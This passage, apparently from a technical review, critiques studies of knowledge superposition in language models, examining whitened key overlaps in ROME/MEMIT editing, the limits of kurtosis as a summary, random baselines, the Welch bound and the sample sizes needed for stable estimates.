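The second conclusion holds for the Nokia phones and the editions of Windows, whose keys separate in GPT-J, but not for the seven persistent pairs. The overlap between Ulyanov and Nekrasov rises from about 0.74 in GPT-2 Small to 1.00 in GPT-J, so the two men's keys are less distinct at this layer in the larger model.

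Hu and colleagues also write that if an editor changes Mayakovsky's native language to French in the first layer, the model will give French as Bukovsky's too. The formula implies this for the layer's output, but they present it as an illustration and report no measurements for it.

### Trends with size, depth and model family

To compare whole matrices, Hu and colleagues reduced each distribution to its kurtosis. This is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance:

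kurtosis = average of (p − mean)⁴ / (average of (p − mean)²)²

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and the value is much larger when rare extreme entries dominate the variance. Hu and colleagues treat higher kurtosis as a sign of weaker superposition because the higher-kurtosis distributions in their plots are also more concentrated around zero. But a few collisions alone can raise the kurtosis, so higher kurtosis may not mean weaker superposition.

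Hu and colleagues compared eight models from the three families that include more than one size: GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2. Within each family, kurtosis tended to rise with model size. At layer 0, the matrices for GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large and GPT-J also have progressively fewer visible entries off the diagonal. They conclude that larger models have more capacity and can therefore store facts with less overlap.

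They call the trend a scaling law, which usually means a formula that predicts some quantity from a model's size. But they show only curves of kurtosis across layers for three sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia and two of Llama-2, without a fitted formula or a table of values. Hidden width also grows with parameter count in each family, so some of the increasing concentration around zero would occur even if the keys pointed in random directions.

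A relation between model size and overlap is better established for the vectors that represent tokens in the output layer than for the keys of facts. Liu, Liu and Gore found that the average squared overlap between these token vectors is inversely proportional to the model's width, as it would be for random vectors. They tested models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters, according to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*. Hu and colleagues measured the keys of facts in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

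Hu and colleagues also suggest that weaker superposition explains why larger models are more intelligent and better at answering questions that require a lot of knowledge. They did not measure either ability. Their data also can't show such a link, because they chose 128 facts that all eleven models complete correctly, so the models differ in overlap but not in accuracy.

Early layers have higher kurtosis than later ones, which Hu and colleagues interpret as weaker superposition near the input. Their explanation is that early layers process surface features such as syntax, which occur in most texts, while later layers process meanings, each of which is relevant only occasionally. This is consistent with the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, in which rarely active features were the ones that came to share dimensions. But Hu and colleagues did not measure how often any feature is active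 in these layers. Their interpretation is also in tension with a pair on their own list, Mac OS X 10.1 and Windows 8.1, which share the same key in layer 0 of GPT-J, where superposition should be among the weakest.

The GPT-2 and Pythia model families also reach higher kurtosis than Llama-2 with fewer parameters, and Hu and colleagues infer that the Llama-2 architecture encourages more superposition. They cite another paper by Elhage and colleagues, on an alternative activation function, as evidence that design can influence how sparse a model's representations are. Architecture may well play a part, but the three families also differ in training text, amount of training and how they divide words into tokens. Isolating the effect of architecture would require comparing models that differ only in architecture.

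### Angles before and after whitening

In a separate comparison, Hu and colleagues measured the angles between keys in the last layer of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with and without whitening. The angles between whitened keys cluster around 90 degrees, with a long tail, but those between raw keys show no tendency towards 90 degrees. They conclude that superposition of knowledge occurs among the whitened keys and not among the raw ones. They add that they derived their notion of superposition, whereas the usual one, which concerns raw activations, is a heuristic assumption. Much later research relies on that assumption, including work on sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations down into separate features.

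The difference between the raw and whitened angles is better evidence about whitening than about storage. A component shared by all keys could explain the raw angles, and at this hidden width whitening alone typically brings the keys of ordinary text to within about half a degree of a right angle. The long tail is therefore the more interesting part of the result. The derivation applies to ROME-type edits and does not prove that a model uses whitened directions to store facts.

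The last layer is also an odd place to look for stored facts. In Meng and colleagues' account, recall relies on attention in higher layers, but no attention follows the last MLP layer. That layer's output at the end of "Danielle Darrieux" can affect the model's prediction of the next word, but it cannot reach the later position where the model has to predict "French".

Liu, Si and colleagues, by contrast, describe the raw keys of different subjects as naturally orthogonal. They found an average cosine of 0.04, or an angle of about 88 degrees, in samples from S2RKE, a benchmark with several facts about each subject.

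The two results are hard to reconcile fully, but they do not directly contradict each other. Liu, Si and colleagues studied edits to early and middle layers, while Hu and colleagues plotted angles from the last layer and looked at the whole distribution rather than an average. Measuring raw and whitened angles for the same facts in every layer of one model would settle the matter.

### Later measurements and newer models

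No published study appears to have computed overlap matrices of this kind for a model released in 2025 or 2026. The closest later work uses models of the same generation or older. Liu, Si and colleagues tested Qwen2.5, which was released in September 2024, and they report average raw cosines instead of the coefficient p.

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaEdit*, measured something closer to p in GPT2-XL and Llama-3-8B. They wrote each edit as the outer product of two vectors, one that changes the output and one that determines how strongly a given key triggers the change. The dot product of this second vector with another fact's key is then the share of the edit that reaches the other fact. For MEMIT with one fact per edit, this share is

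kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / (1 + kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ)

which is p(i,j) with 1 added to the denominator. Cao and colleagues found that the average share was much smaller with AlphaEdit, a method that confines edits to directions which existing keys hardly use, than with MEMIT. But they published only averages over pairs, and positive and negative shares can cancel in an average. Their figures therefore can't confirm or contradict the sharp peak and heavy tails that Hu and colleagues found.

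The recipe would carry over directly to newer models that have a single MLP layer in each block. Many recent open models instead split this layer into smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. If two subjects pass through different output matrices, editing the matrix one subject uses has no direct effect on the other subject. Measuring overlap in such a model would require a separate covariance matrix for each expert and a record of which experts each subject's last token reaches.

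## Which number should summarise the overlaps

An overlap matrix for 128 facts has 16,256 entries off the diagonal, so comparing layers or models requires reducing each matrix to a few numbers. Hu and colleagues chose kurtosis. Their conclusions about model size, depth and architecture depend largely on the rule that higher kurtosis means weaker superposition, but that rule fails in simple cases. A safer approach is to compare the overlaps with those that whitening and high dimension would produce on their own, and to count the few extreme pairs separately.

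### Kurtosis and the size of the overlaps

Halving every off-diagonal entry of P weakens the overlap, because each edit then passes on half as much to every other fact. The kurtosis stays the same, however, because the average fourth power and the squared variance both fall to a sixteenth. Two models could therefore differ tenfold in how much their facts disturb one another and still have identical kurtosis. *The Statistical Meaning of Kurtosis and Its New Application* points out that low kurtosis is easy to confuse with high variance, although distributions with the same kurtosis can have different variances. Treating high kurtosis as a sign of small overlaps makes the same mistake, since it confuses the shape of the distribution with its spread.

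Kurtosis also does not measure the sharp peak at zero. Westfall (2014) argues in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P* that it reflects extreme values and contains almost no information about the shape of the peak. This is because kurtosis is the average of z⁴, where z is an entry's distance from the mean in standard deviations. An entry within one standard deviation of the mean adds at most 1 to the sum of z⁴, while an entry 30 standard deviations away adds 810,000. In a normal distribution, the 68% of values within one standard deviation contribute only about 0.11 to the total kurtosis of 3.

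Not every statistician goes as far as Westfall. SAS's *Does this kurtosis make my tail look fat?* (2014) presents his view alongside an older definition, in which kurtosis rises as probability moves from the shoulders of a distribution into both its centre and its tails. This helps explain why sharp peaks and high kurtosis go together in Hu and colleagues' plots. A few very large overlaps inflate the standard deviation, which makes the remaining entries look tightly packed by comparison. But kurtosis is independent of scale under the older definition too, so it still doesn't measure how large the overlaps are.

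### Fewer collisions can raise the kurtosis

A simple mixture shows how kurtosis responds to collisions. It is an illustrative calculation modelled on layer 0 of GPT-J, not one of Hu and colleagues' results. Let a small share e of the off-diagonal entries equal 1, and let the rest follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The entries equal to 1 contribute e to both the average square and the average fourth power. The others contribute about s² to the average square and 3s⁴ to the average fourth power. The overall mean is so close to zero that it hardly matters, which gives

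kurtosis ≈ (e + 3s⁴) / (e + s²)²

GPT-J has 14 entries of 1.00, so e = 14/16,256, or 0.00086. With s = 0.01, the kurtosis is about 930. The table varies the number of entries equal to 1 and keeps s fixed. The last column gives the root-mean-square (RMS) overlap, the square root of the average squared entry.

| Entries equal to 1 | Kurtosis | RMS overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 2,470 | 0.015 |
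| 7 | 1,530 | 0.023 |
| 14 | 930 | 0.031 |
| 28 | 520 | 0.043 |

The RMS overlap rises with every added collision. The kurtosis jumps from 3 to almost 2,500 when the first pair of facts collides, then falls with each further collision. The kurtosis is highest when the collisions and all the other entries contribute equally to the variance, at e = s². Under Hu and colleagues' rule, the sample with 28 entries equal to 1 would correctly count as having stronger superposition than the one with 14, but the sample with none would wrongly count as having by far the strongest.

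One duplicate in the data can shift the kurtosis. Two of the 14 entries in GPT-J come from the University of Washington, which appears twice in the data. Setting those two entries to ordinary values raises the kurtosis in the mixture from about 930 to about 1,050, although the model is unchanged.

Kurtosis responds to the bulk of the entries when there are some collisions. With 14 entries equal to 1, halving s to 0.005 raises it to about 1,100, and doubling s to 0.02 lowers it to about 540. We therefore can't tell from a rise in kurtosis alone whether typical overlaps have become smaller, collisions have become rarer, or the first collision has appeared.

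### What whitening fixes in advance

Whitening fixes the average of p(i,j)² over the reference text at 1/‖uᵢ‖², so a typical overlap with an ordinary token is about 1/√d, however the model stores its facts. Hu and colleagues do not use this baseline. If the whitened keys differ in length, the average of 1/‖uᵢ‖² over keys is somewhat higher than 1/d, so 1/√d slightly underestimates the typical overlap for keys drawn from the reference text.

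The fixed average squared overlap also limits how common collisions can be in ordinary text. A reference token with exactly the same key as fact i has an overlap of 1 with it, so if such tokens made up more than 1/‖uᵢ‖² of the text, the average would exceed its fixed value. For a key of average length, at most one token in 3,072 can share it in GPT-2 Small, and at most one in 16,384 in GPT-J. Wider models therefore look cleaner partly because of the whitening.

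The baseline falls as models get larger, by a factor of 2.3 from GPT-2 Small to GPT-J, 1.4 from Pythia-1B to Pythia-6.9B, and 1.1 between the two Llama-2 models. The claim that larger models separate facts better is therefore supported only if typical overlap falls by a larger factor than the baseline does.

Width can even produce rising kurtosis without any change in the collisions. Suppose that each of the four models in Hu and colleagues' main comparison had the same 14 entries equal to 1, with all other entries normal and of standard deviation 1/√d. The mixture formula then gives the following values:

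| Model | Hidden width d | Baseline 1/√d | Kurtosis with 14 entries equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3,072 | 0.018 | 610 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4,096 | 0.016 | 700 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5,120 | 0.014 | 770 |
| GPT-J | 16,384 | 0.008 | 1,010 |

This pattern contains no information about how any of the models arranges its knowledge, although it looks like a scaling law for knowledge. The published trend may not have the same cause. To find out, one would have to divide the measured overlaps by the baseline and see whether a trend remains.

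Overlaps between facts can still differ from the baseline, because the constraint applies to an average over all the reference tokens and facts are a special subset of text. Each key in a sample of facts has only 127 partners, many of them with related subjects or similar names. One collision among those partners produces an average squared overlap of 1/127, about 129 times the baseline in GPT-J. The same collision in the reference text would have almost no effect on its average.

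The top-20 lists that Hu and colleagues published allow a partial check. If the 16,256 off-diagonal entries all had the baseline size, their squares would add up to about 5.3 in GPT-2 Small and 1.0 in GPT-J. The squares of the 20 listed entries alone add up to 13.9 in GPT-2 Small, 13.8 in GPT-2 Medium, 13.5 in GPT-2 Large and 14.1 in GPT-J, so the measured facts are clearly not a random sample of directions. Because the largest overlaps contribute nearly the same amount in all four models, if the total overlap at this layer falls with model size, the fall must come from the thousands of smaller entries, for which the baseline also predicts a fall.

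The lists don't show how much the smaller entries contribute. They also don't give the lengths of the whitened keys, so the baseline for these facts may differ from 1/√d. A key that points in directions rarely used in ordinary text has a longer whitened vector, and so a lower baseline. Anyone who computes p already has the exact length, since the denominator of p is ‖uᵢ‖².

### An earlier dispute over whitened vectors

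Researchers have already debated this question for a different set of vectors. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied how models represent concepts such as "animal" and "mammal". They whitened the vectors that a model's output layer assigns to tokens, then derived a vector for each concept from the words that belong to it. Their theory predicts certain right angles, such as one between the vector for "animal" and the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". In the model Gemma-2B, they found the predicted pattern for animals and for many other categories in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific.

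In *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, critics ran the same code on categories that should not show the pattern. One set contained emotions. Joy and sadness are opposites, so the critics expected words for joy to have negative values along the sadness direction, but the values were spread around zero. Another set consisted of five meaningless categories, each with about a hundred unrelated words, and these showed the same right angles as the animals.

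A longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, adds a test with an untrained output matrix filled with random numbers. The geometry was again the same, so training cannot have produced it. The critics explain that if a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal. The predicted right angles would then hold for any consistent system of categories, including an invented one, such as the paper's sorting of six letters of the alphabet into "bleggs" and "rubes". Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so the right angles hold only approximately, with errors of about 1/√d. The measured overlaps would have to be clearly smaller than that to count as evidence.

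According to the critics, Park and colleagues replied by email with new results that used stricter shuffled controls. They also argued that joy and sadness need not point in opposite directions under their definition, because some contexts make both words more likely. Their argument about emotions is reasonable, but it does not explain the random matrix. A later paper, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), takes a middle position. It uses the statistics of which words occur near each other to derive that the main axes of variation should separate categories from coarse to fine, and it finds this pattern in both language models and word2vec, an older method of representing words as vectors. On this account, the hierarchy is real but need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions.

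The dispute also applies to the keys of facts. Park and colleagues' evidence consisted of overlaps near zero, which random vectors also produce. Random vectors produce the peak in Hu and colleagues' distributions too, but not the collisions, so the criticism doesn't apply to the collisions.

The critics' case, in which there are more dimensions than vectors, has an exact counterpart for facts. If someone estimated C from the 128 sampled keys, with a suitable substitute for the missing inverse, every off-diagonal entry of P would be zero, provided that no key was a weighted sum of the others. Even two keys one degree apart would appear perfectly separate. Hu and colleagues avoid this by estimating C from Wikipedia text, but the example shows that zeros off the diagonal can result solely from the choice of reference data.

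Hu and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors. The simplest control gives each fact a random direction but keeps the measured length of its whitened key, because p depends on length. If half of the whitened keys are twice as long as the others, the kurtosis is about 5.5 instead of 3, even when all directions are random. A stricter control takes keys from randomly chosen tokens of ordinary text, which preserves any structure that language gives to keys in general.

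An untrained network of the same design would be even more informative. It should process the same 128 subjects and needs its own covariance matrix. Any overlaps in its activations could come from words and tokens that the names share, but not from learned knowledge.

### Squared overlaps and the Welch bound

Liu, Liu and Gore summarised overlap by its average square because, in their toy models, the error in reconstructing one feature is a sum of its squared overlaps with the others. This ties the average square to performance. Similarly, if many edits change values by equal amounts in unrelated directions, the squared disturbance to another fact is the squared length of one change times the sum of the squared overlap coefficients. Unlike kurtosis, a root-mean-square overlap can therefore be interpreted directly in terms of damage.

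They found that the average squared overlap falls roughly as 1/width for the token vectors of language models, but they describe their data as "quite noisy" and did not fit a line. Random vectors follow the same trend, so the finding shows that many vectors share few dimensions, not that training has arranged them well.

To judge the arrangement one needs to know the best that is possible. For N vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, with N larger than d, the largest absolute cosine between any two is at least

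κ = √((N − d) / (d(N − 1)))

This is the Welch bound, the 1974 result that Liu and colleagues use. It is also a lower bound on the root-mean-square cosine. At the hidden width of GPT-2 Small, κ is 0.013 for twice as many vectors as dimensions and 0.0175 for 50,000 vectors, and it never exceeds 0.018. Nobody knows the exact number of stored facts, but it hardly affects κ once N is much larger than d.

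An arrangement of vectors reaches the bound only if all pairs have the same absolute cosine. Random vectors have nearly the same average squared cosine as such an arrangement, but their absolute cosines vary, with a mean of about 0.80/√d and a standard deviation of about 0.60/√d. We can therefore tell a careful arrangement from a random one by the spread of the absolute cosines, but not by the average square. In their toy models, Liu and colleagues found that the spread among the most strongly represented features was mostly far below that of random vectors, except in models where a few features were much more frequent than the rest. Weakly represented features overlapped more than the bound requires. They reported the comparison with random vectors only for the toy models, not for the language models.

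Kurtosis also gives an odd result for the ideal arrangement, which keeps the largest overlap as small as possible. If all overlaps have the same size and half of them are negative, every overlap is exactly one standard deviation from the mean, and the kurtosis is 1, the lowest value any distribution can have. Hu and colleagues' rule would therefore rate this arrangement as the strongest superposition of all.

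The Welch bound has two drawbacks for measured facts. First, a sample of 128 keys is far smaller than d, so the bound for the sample is zero, and a comparison requires assuming many more facts outside the sample. Second, if all whitened keys of the reference text have the same length, their root-mean-square cosine exactly equals the bound, whatever the model has learned. Only the largest overlaps and the spread can then be better or worse depending on the model.

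The ratio of the largest cosine to the bound is not very informative for the published lists either. Excluding the University of Washington, the largest whitened cosine implied by the listed coefficients is about 0.93 in GPT-2 Small, or 52 times the bound, and 1.00 in GPT-J, or 128 times the bound. Both ratios are near the maximum of √d, which is 55 in GPT-2 Small and 128 in GPT-J. The ratio shows that a collision exists, but not how many there are.

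Recording the largest off-diagonal entry in each row of P solves this. For each fact, that entry is the share of an edit that reaches the most exposed other fact. If the other 127 facts lay in random directions, it would typically be about 0.05 in GPT-2 Small and 0.02 in GPT-J. In layer 0 of GPT-J, 14 of the 128 facts have a coefficient of 1.00 with another fact, and the published list implies that none of the other 114 has a coefficient above 0.13. These figures describe the matrix better than a kurtosis in the hundreds. The largest entry tends to grow with the number of facts in the sample, so it is comparable only between samples of the same size.

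### Counting features instead of measuring angles

A different approach estimates how many separate features a layer uses and compares the number with its neurons. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, do this with a sparse autoencoder. They run it on many samples, add up the activation of each feature that it finds, and divide by the total for all features. With aᵢ as the resulting share of feature i and N as the number of neurons, they define

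F = exp(−Σ aᵢ ln aᵢ)

ψ = F / N

The negated sum is the Shannon entropy of the shares, and F is the effective number of features. Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, F is only about 2.6, because rarely used features count for less. A ratio ψ above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons, which Bereska and colleagues define as superposition.

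The method was tested on 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into 5 neurons. The autoencoder's estimates correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed directly from the toy models' weights. An older measure based on the size of the weights failed when applied to the autoencoder. As the autoencoder got larger, the feature count levelled off if the training penalty for using many features was strong enough, but under a weak penalty the autoencoder kept splitting features into finer ones.

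These choices make the absolute numbers uncertain. For one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, Bereska and colleagues report 21,000 active features and 5,600 effective ones, but a chart caption gives 10,000 for the same layer. They recommend comparing only networks analysed with identical settings. Their entropy formula also treats features as independent, although real features often occur together.

A more basic limitation for stored facts is that F depends on how strongly features are active and not on the angles between their directions. If F is greater than N, some directions must overlap, but the index does not identify which ones. Two subjects with identical keys activate the same features, and this problem does not show up in ψ. An overlap matrix, however, cannot count features. Bereska and colleagues note that even the covariance matrix of the activations has a rank of at most N, so methods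 based on it can't detect more features than there are neurons. The effective number of features and the overlap coefficient measure different things, so neither can replace the other.

### What to report together

The table compares the candidates. The values for random directions assume a sample of 128 facts with whitened keys of equal length. The median absolute overlap is an addition that describes the typical pair. It is the middle value when all entries are ranked by size, ignoring sign.

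| Summary | Formula | Random directions, GPT-2 Small / GPT-J | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis | average of z⁴ | 3 / 3 | rare extreme entries | the size of overlaps; falls as collisions accumulate |
| Median absolute overlap | median of \|p(i,j)\| | 0.012 / 0.005 | size of a typical overlap | collisions |
| RMS overlap | √(average of p(i,j)²) | 0.018 / 0.008 | total overlap | whether it comes from a few pairs or from many |
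| Largest overlap per fact | largest p(i,j) in row i | about 0.05 / 0.02 | facts with a close partner | small overlaps that add up |
| Largest cosine relative to the Welch bound | largest \|whitened cosine\| / κ | about 4 / 4 | distance from the best worst case | the number of collisions |
| Effective features per neuron | ψ = F / N | does not depend on angles | more features than neurons | which facts overlap |

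The median and the RMS overlap are most useful together, because the ratio between them shows how much a few pairs dominate. The RMS is about 1.5 times the median for normally distributed entries, and about 4.6 times the median in the mixture with 14 entries equal to 1. Both are easier to interpret if each entry p(i,j) is first divided by its own baseline, 1/‖uᵢ‖. The typical size for ordinary text is then 1 at any width, so GPT-2 Small and GPT-J can be compared.

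Collisions need a separate count and a list of the facts involved, so that readers can spot duplicates such as the University of Washington. Two facts could count as colliding if the whitened cosine between their keys is above, say, 0.9, since this measure does not depend on the keys' lengths. The distribution of each fact's largest overlap then shows whether the remaining facts are well separated or only just below the threshold.

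Researchers should report all of these numbers for the random and untrained controls too. Publishing the lengths of the whitened keys and the matrix P itself would be even better, because others could then compute whatever summary they prefer, and 16,384 numbers per layer take up little space. Researchers can still use kurtosis to test for heavy tails, but they should not use it to rank models by how strongly their facts overlap.

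## How many facts and how much reference text a stable estimate needs

An overlap matrix depends on two samples: the facts whose keys fill its rows and columns, and the reference text used to estimate the covariance matrix C. Hu and colleagues checked whether they had enough facts, but they don't report how much text they used. Their 128 facts are enough to measure a typical overlap but too few to count collisions reliably. The amount of text matters mainly for small overlaps, because they can't be distinguished from errors in C.

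### The published convergence test

Hu and colleagues varied the number of facts, m, from 16 to 128 in steps of 16. For each of the eleven models, they plotted the distribution of the off-diagonal entries at these sample sizes and judged by eye that its shape had settled before m = 128. They state in the main text that the kurtosis has converged at this point and refer to an appendix for details, but there they argue only from the shape of the curves and give no kurtosis values.

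These are different claims, because kurtosis depends mostly on rare extreme entries, which hardly show in a smoothed curve. Take the earlier mixture for layer 0 of GPT-J, in which 14 of the 16,256 entries equal 1 and the rest are normal with a standard deviation of 0.01. With a common default smoothing setting, the collisions produce a bump about 0.2% as high as the central peak. On a chart 10 centimetres tall, the bump would be 0.2 millimetres high, too small to notice.

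The largest sample has 128 facts, so the test can't show whether the last curve would change with more facts. Hu and colleagues report no repeated draws of the same size and no error bars. They don't specify whether each smaller sample was part of the largest one. If it was, some agreement was inevitable, since 112 of the 128 facts supply 76% of the entries in the full matrix.

### Why 16,256 entries are not 16,256 observations

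The entries all come from 128 keys, and each fact takes part in 254 entries, 127 in its row and 127 in its column. The entries in row i share the denominator ‖uᵢ‖², so an unusually short whitened key inflates the whole row. Facts with similar names also produce several high entries at once. In GPT-2 Small, three of the 20 highest entries are overlaps between Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2012, Windows Vista and Windows 95, so a sample without Windows 2000 would have lacked all three.

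The standard theory for this situation comes from Hoeffding's *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* (1948). A U-statistic is the average of a function over all ways of choosing a fixed number of different items from a sample. The average overlap, the average squared overlap and the share of entries above 0.9 are all U-statistics whose items are facts, chosen two at a time. Hoeffding averages over ordered selections, so the definition also fits a coefficient that depends on the order of the two facts.

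For independent random draws, a U-statistic is unbiased, meaning its average over many samples matches the population value, even when each sample has only 16 facts. Kurtosis is a ratio built from several averages, so it can be biased in small samples.

The theory also gives the size of the error. Let h be a quantity that belongs to an unordered pair, such as the average of p(i,j)² and p(j,i)². The variance of its average over m facts is

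Var(U) = [2 / (m(m − 1))] × [2(m − 2) ζ₁ + ζ₂]

Here ζ₂ is the variance of h over all pairs in the population, and ζ₁ is the variance across facts of each fact's average h with all other facts. If every fact has the same average, ζ₁ is zero and the error is the same as for m(m − 1)/2 independent pairs. If some facts overlap more with the rest on average than others do, the first term is about 4ζ₁/m and dominates in large samples. Using four times as many facts then only halves the error, although it gives about 16 times as many pairs.

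A researcher with a single sample can estimate the sampling error by resampling, but should resample facts rather than individual entries. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws 128 facts with replacement from the original 128, recomputes the statistic from their rows and columns, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results is the estimate of the error.

A bootstrap sample is drawn with replacement, so it includes some facts more than once, and a fact has an overlap of exactly 1 with its own copy. An average sample contains about 64 such pairs, which add about 127 artificial entries of 1 to the matrix. GPT-J has only 14 real entries of 1 at layer 0, so the artificial entries would far outnumber the real collisions unless the researcher leaves them out.

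The relative error in the number of these collisions depends heavily on which unit is treated as independent. Treating the 14 entries as independent gives 27%, but they come from only seven pairs, each counted in both directions. Treating the pairs as independent gives 38%. A bootstrap over facts, with the artificial entries left out, gives about 63%. This is too high if all facts are equally likely to collide, because the bootstrap adds random variation at both ends of each pair. If some facts are more prone to collisions than others, 38% is too low.

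A researcher could avoid the problem by drawing fresh samples. CounterFact has 21,919 records, enough to draw many separate sets of 128 facts and measure directly how much the results vary.

### The centre settles long before the tail

The table gives illustrative estimates of what samples of different sizes would show at layer 0 of GPT-J. These are not results from Hu and colleagues. The calculations use the published rate of 7 colliding pairs among 8,128 as the true rate and assume that pairs collide independently. For the central peak, they assume normally distributed overlaps and count each pair once.

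| Facts | Pairs | Error in the width of the central peak | Expected colliding pairs | Draws without any collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 120 | 6% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 32 | 496 | 3% | 0.4 | 65% |
| 64 | 2,016 | 1.6% | 1.7 | 18% |
| 128 | 8,128 | 0.8% | 7 | 0.1% |
| 480 | 114,960 | 0.2% | 99 | practically none |

Sixteen facts are enough to plot the central peak to within about 6%, an error barely noticeable when comparing curves, so it is unsurprising that the plotted curves settled early. But about nine in ten samples of that size contain no collisions, so their agreement is little evidence about the tail.

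When a layer's collisions are as few and extreme as the mixture's, its kurtosis must change greatly with the number of facts, even though the curve stays almost the same. The kurtosis of a set of values cannot exceed the number of values, so with 16 facts, which give 240 off-diagonal entries, it cannot exceed 240. Most samples of 16 facts from the mixture have a kurtosis of about 3, and nearly all the others contain a single colliding pair, which gives about 115. At 128 facts, the mixture has a kurtosis of about 930.

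The kurtosis is also imprecise at 128 facts. A count of 7 colliding pairs has a typical error of √7, or 2.6, which is the 38% mentioned above. About four in five new draws of 128 facts would contain between 4 and 10 colliding pairs. In the mixture, 4 pairs give a kurtosis of about 1,400 and 10 pairs give about 700, so the kurtosis could differ by a factor of two between equally good samples from the same layer.

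Comparisons between models are less noisy than this suggests, because Hu and colleagues gave every model the same facts. A sample with unusually many similar names affects all the models, so some of the error cancels. But the comparison is more precise only for these 128 facts, and the differences between models could be larger or smaller with another 128.

Estimating the number of collisions with an error of 10% requires about 100 collisions. At the published rate, finding that many takes about 116,000 pairs of facts, which can be formed from roughly 480 facts.

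The independence assumption behind this estimate is probably too optimistic. If one fact has the same whitened key as two others, those two must also collide with each other, so collisions tend to come in clusters. Some kinds of name may also collide much more often than others. If only a quarter of all facts can collide, and only with one another, but the overall collision rate stays the same, the variance formula gives an error of 49% at 128 facts instead of 38%, and an error of 10% requires nearly 1,400 facts.

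### How the reference text can create or hide overlap

C has an inverse only if the reference text supplies at least d linearly independent keys (none is a weighted sum of the others). If there are d or fewer such keys, whitening makes them exactly orthogonal, as it did earlier when C came from the 128 sampled keys themselves.

A two-dimensional example shows this. If the reference text consists of the keys a = (1, 0) and b = (1, 0.1), which are about 6 degrees apart, summing their outer products gives a matrix C with rows (2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.01). Then C⁻¹a is (1, −10), and its dot product with b is 1 − 1 = 0, so a and b have no overlap by this measure.

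The key (1, 0.2), which is not in the reference text, lies about another 6 degrees beyond b. Its coefficient is −1 for an edit to a and 2 for an edit to b. With so little reference text, the keys in the sample look perfectly separate even though a similar key outside it has large overlaps with both.

Both distortions persist in weaker form when the number of reference keys, N, is larger than d. For keys in the reference sample, the root-mean-square overlap is

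(1/√d) × √(1 − d/N)

if their whitened lengths are equal. For other keys, errors in C add a random error to each coefficient. If the two keys are really orthogonal after whitening and equally long, this error is typically about 1/√(N − d). For keys in random directions, the measured root-mean-square overlap then rises to

(1/√d) / √(1 − d/N)

The formulas for keys outside the sample assume that the reference keys are independent and normally distributed. Neighbouring words in an article are not independent, so real text needs more tokens to reach the same accuracy. The table shows the GPT-J results as multiples of the baseline 1/√d.

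| Reference keys N | N/d | Overlap among keys in the reference sample | Overlap among other keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,022 | 1.1 | 0.30 | 3.32 |
| 32,768 | 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 100,000 | 6.1 | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| 163,840 | 10 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 1,638,400 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 44 million | 2,686 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The sampled facts' keys usually lie outside the reference sample, so too little text makes typical overlaps look larger than they are. For the same number of reference keys, the effect is stronger in wider models. With 100,000 reference keys, it adds about 9% to the typical overlap in GPT-J but less than 2% in GPT-2 Small. This can't explain why Hu and colleagues found cleaner matrices in larger models, because it would make those matrices look less clean.

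Collisions are much less sensitive to C. The error in a coefficient is proportional to the part of the second key that the first does not share, so the error is zero for identical keys, whose coefficient is 1 whatever the reference text. Adding facts is therefore more useful than adding text if the only goal is to count collisions. More text mainly improves the measurement of small overlaps.

### How much text researchers actually use

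ROME's published procedure uses 100,000 hidden vectors from random Wikipedia articles, and Feucht also describes its sample as 100,000 key vectors. That would be 33 vectors per dimension in GPT-2 Small and 6 in GPT-J. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, gives 100,000 "samples of Wikitext" for GPT-J and 50,000 for GPT-NeoX, a larger model with a hidden width of 24,576. If a sample were one token, GPT-NeoX would have had about two reference keys per dimension.

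Each of MEMIT's 100,000 samples is probably a whole passage of text. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) puts MEMIT's reference text at about 44 million tokens per edited layer, or about 440 tokens per sample.

Running times support this reading. *LOKI* (2026) reports that processing 100,000 Wikipedia samples for all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B takes about 25 hours on an H200 processor and 56 hours on an older A100, whereas Gupta and colleagues needed only a few seconds for tens of thousands of tokens. The 100,000-sample setting is still in use, and *AnyEdit++* calls it standard for MEMIT.

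Hu and colleagues name the Wikipedia snapshot from which they estimated C, but not the number of articles or tokens, so the size of the error from C is unclear. With 44 million tokens, the error would be negligible even in GPT-J, but with 100,000 it would be nearly half as large as the baseline overlap.

Gupta and colleagues also tested how little text an editing method needs. They edited GPT-J, GPT2-XL and Llama-2-7B with C estimated from d, 2d, 3d, 4d and 10d tokens, and compared the results with those from the full 44 million. One of their methods, EMMET, is equivalent to ROME when it makes one edit at a time. The table shows its scores, as percentages, for 1,000 single edits to GPT-J. The first score is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, the second is the same measure on paraphrased prompts, and the third is the share of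 related facts that the edit leaves intact.

| Reference tokens | Edit succeeds | Paraphrases | Related facts intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| d (16,384) | 51.6 | 49.9 | 50.0 |
| 2d | 100.0 | 97.4 | 71.8 |
| 3d | 100.0 | 96.7 | 75.2 |
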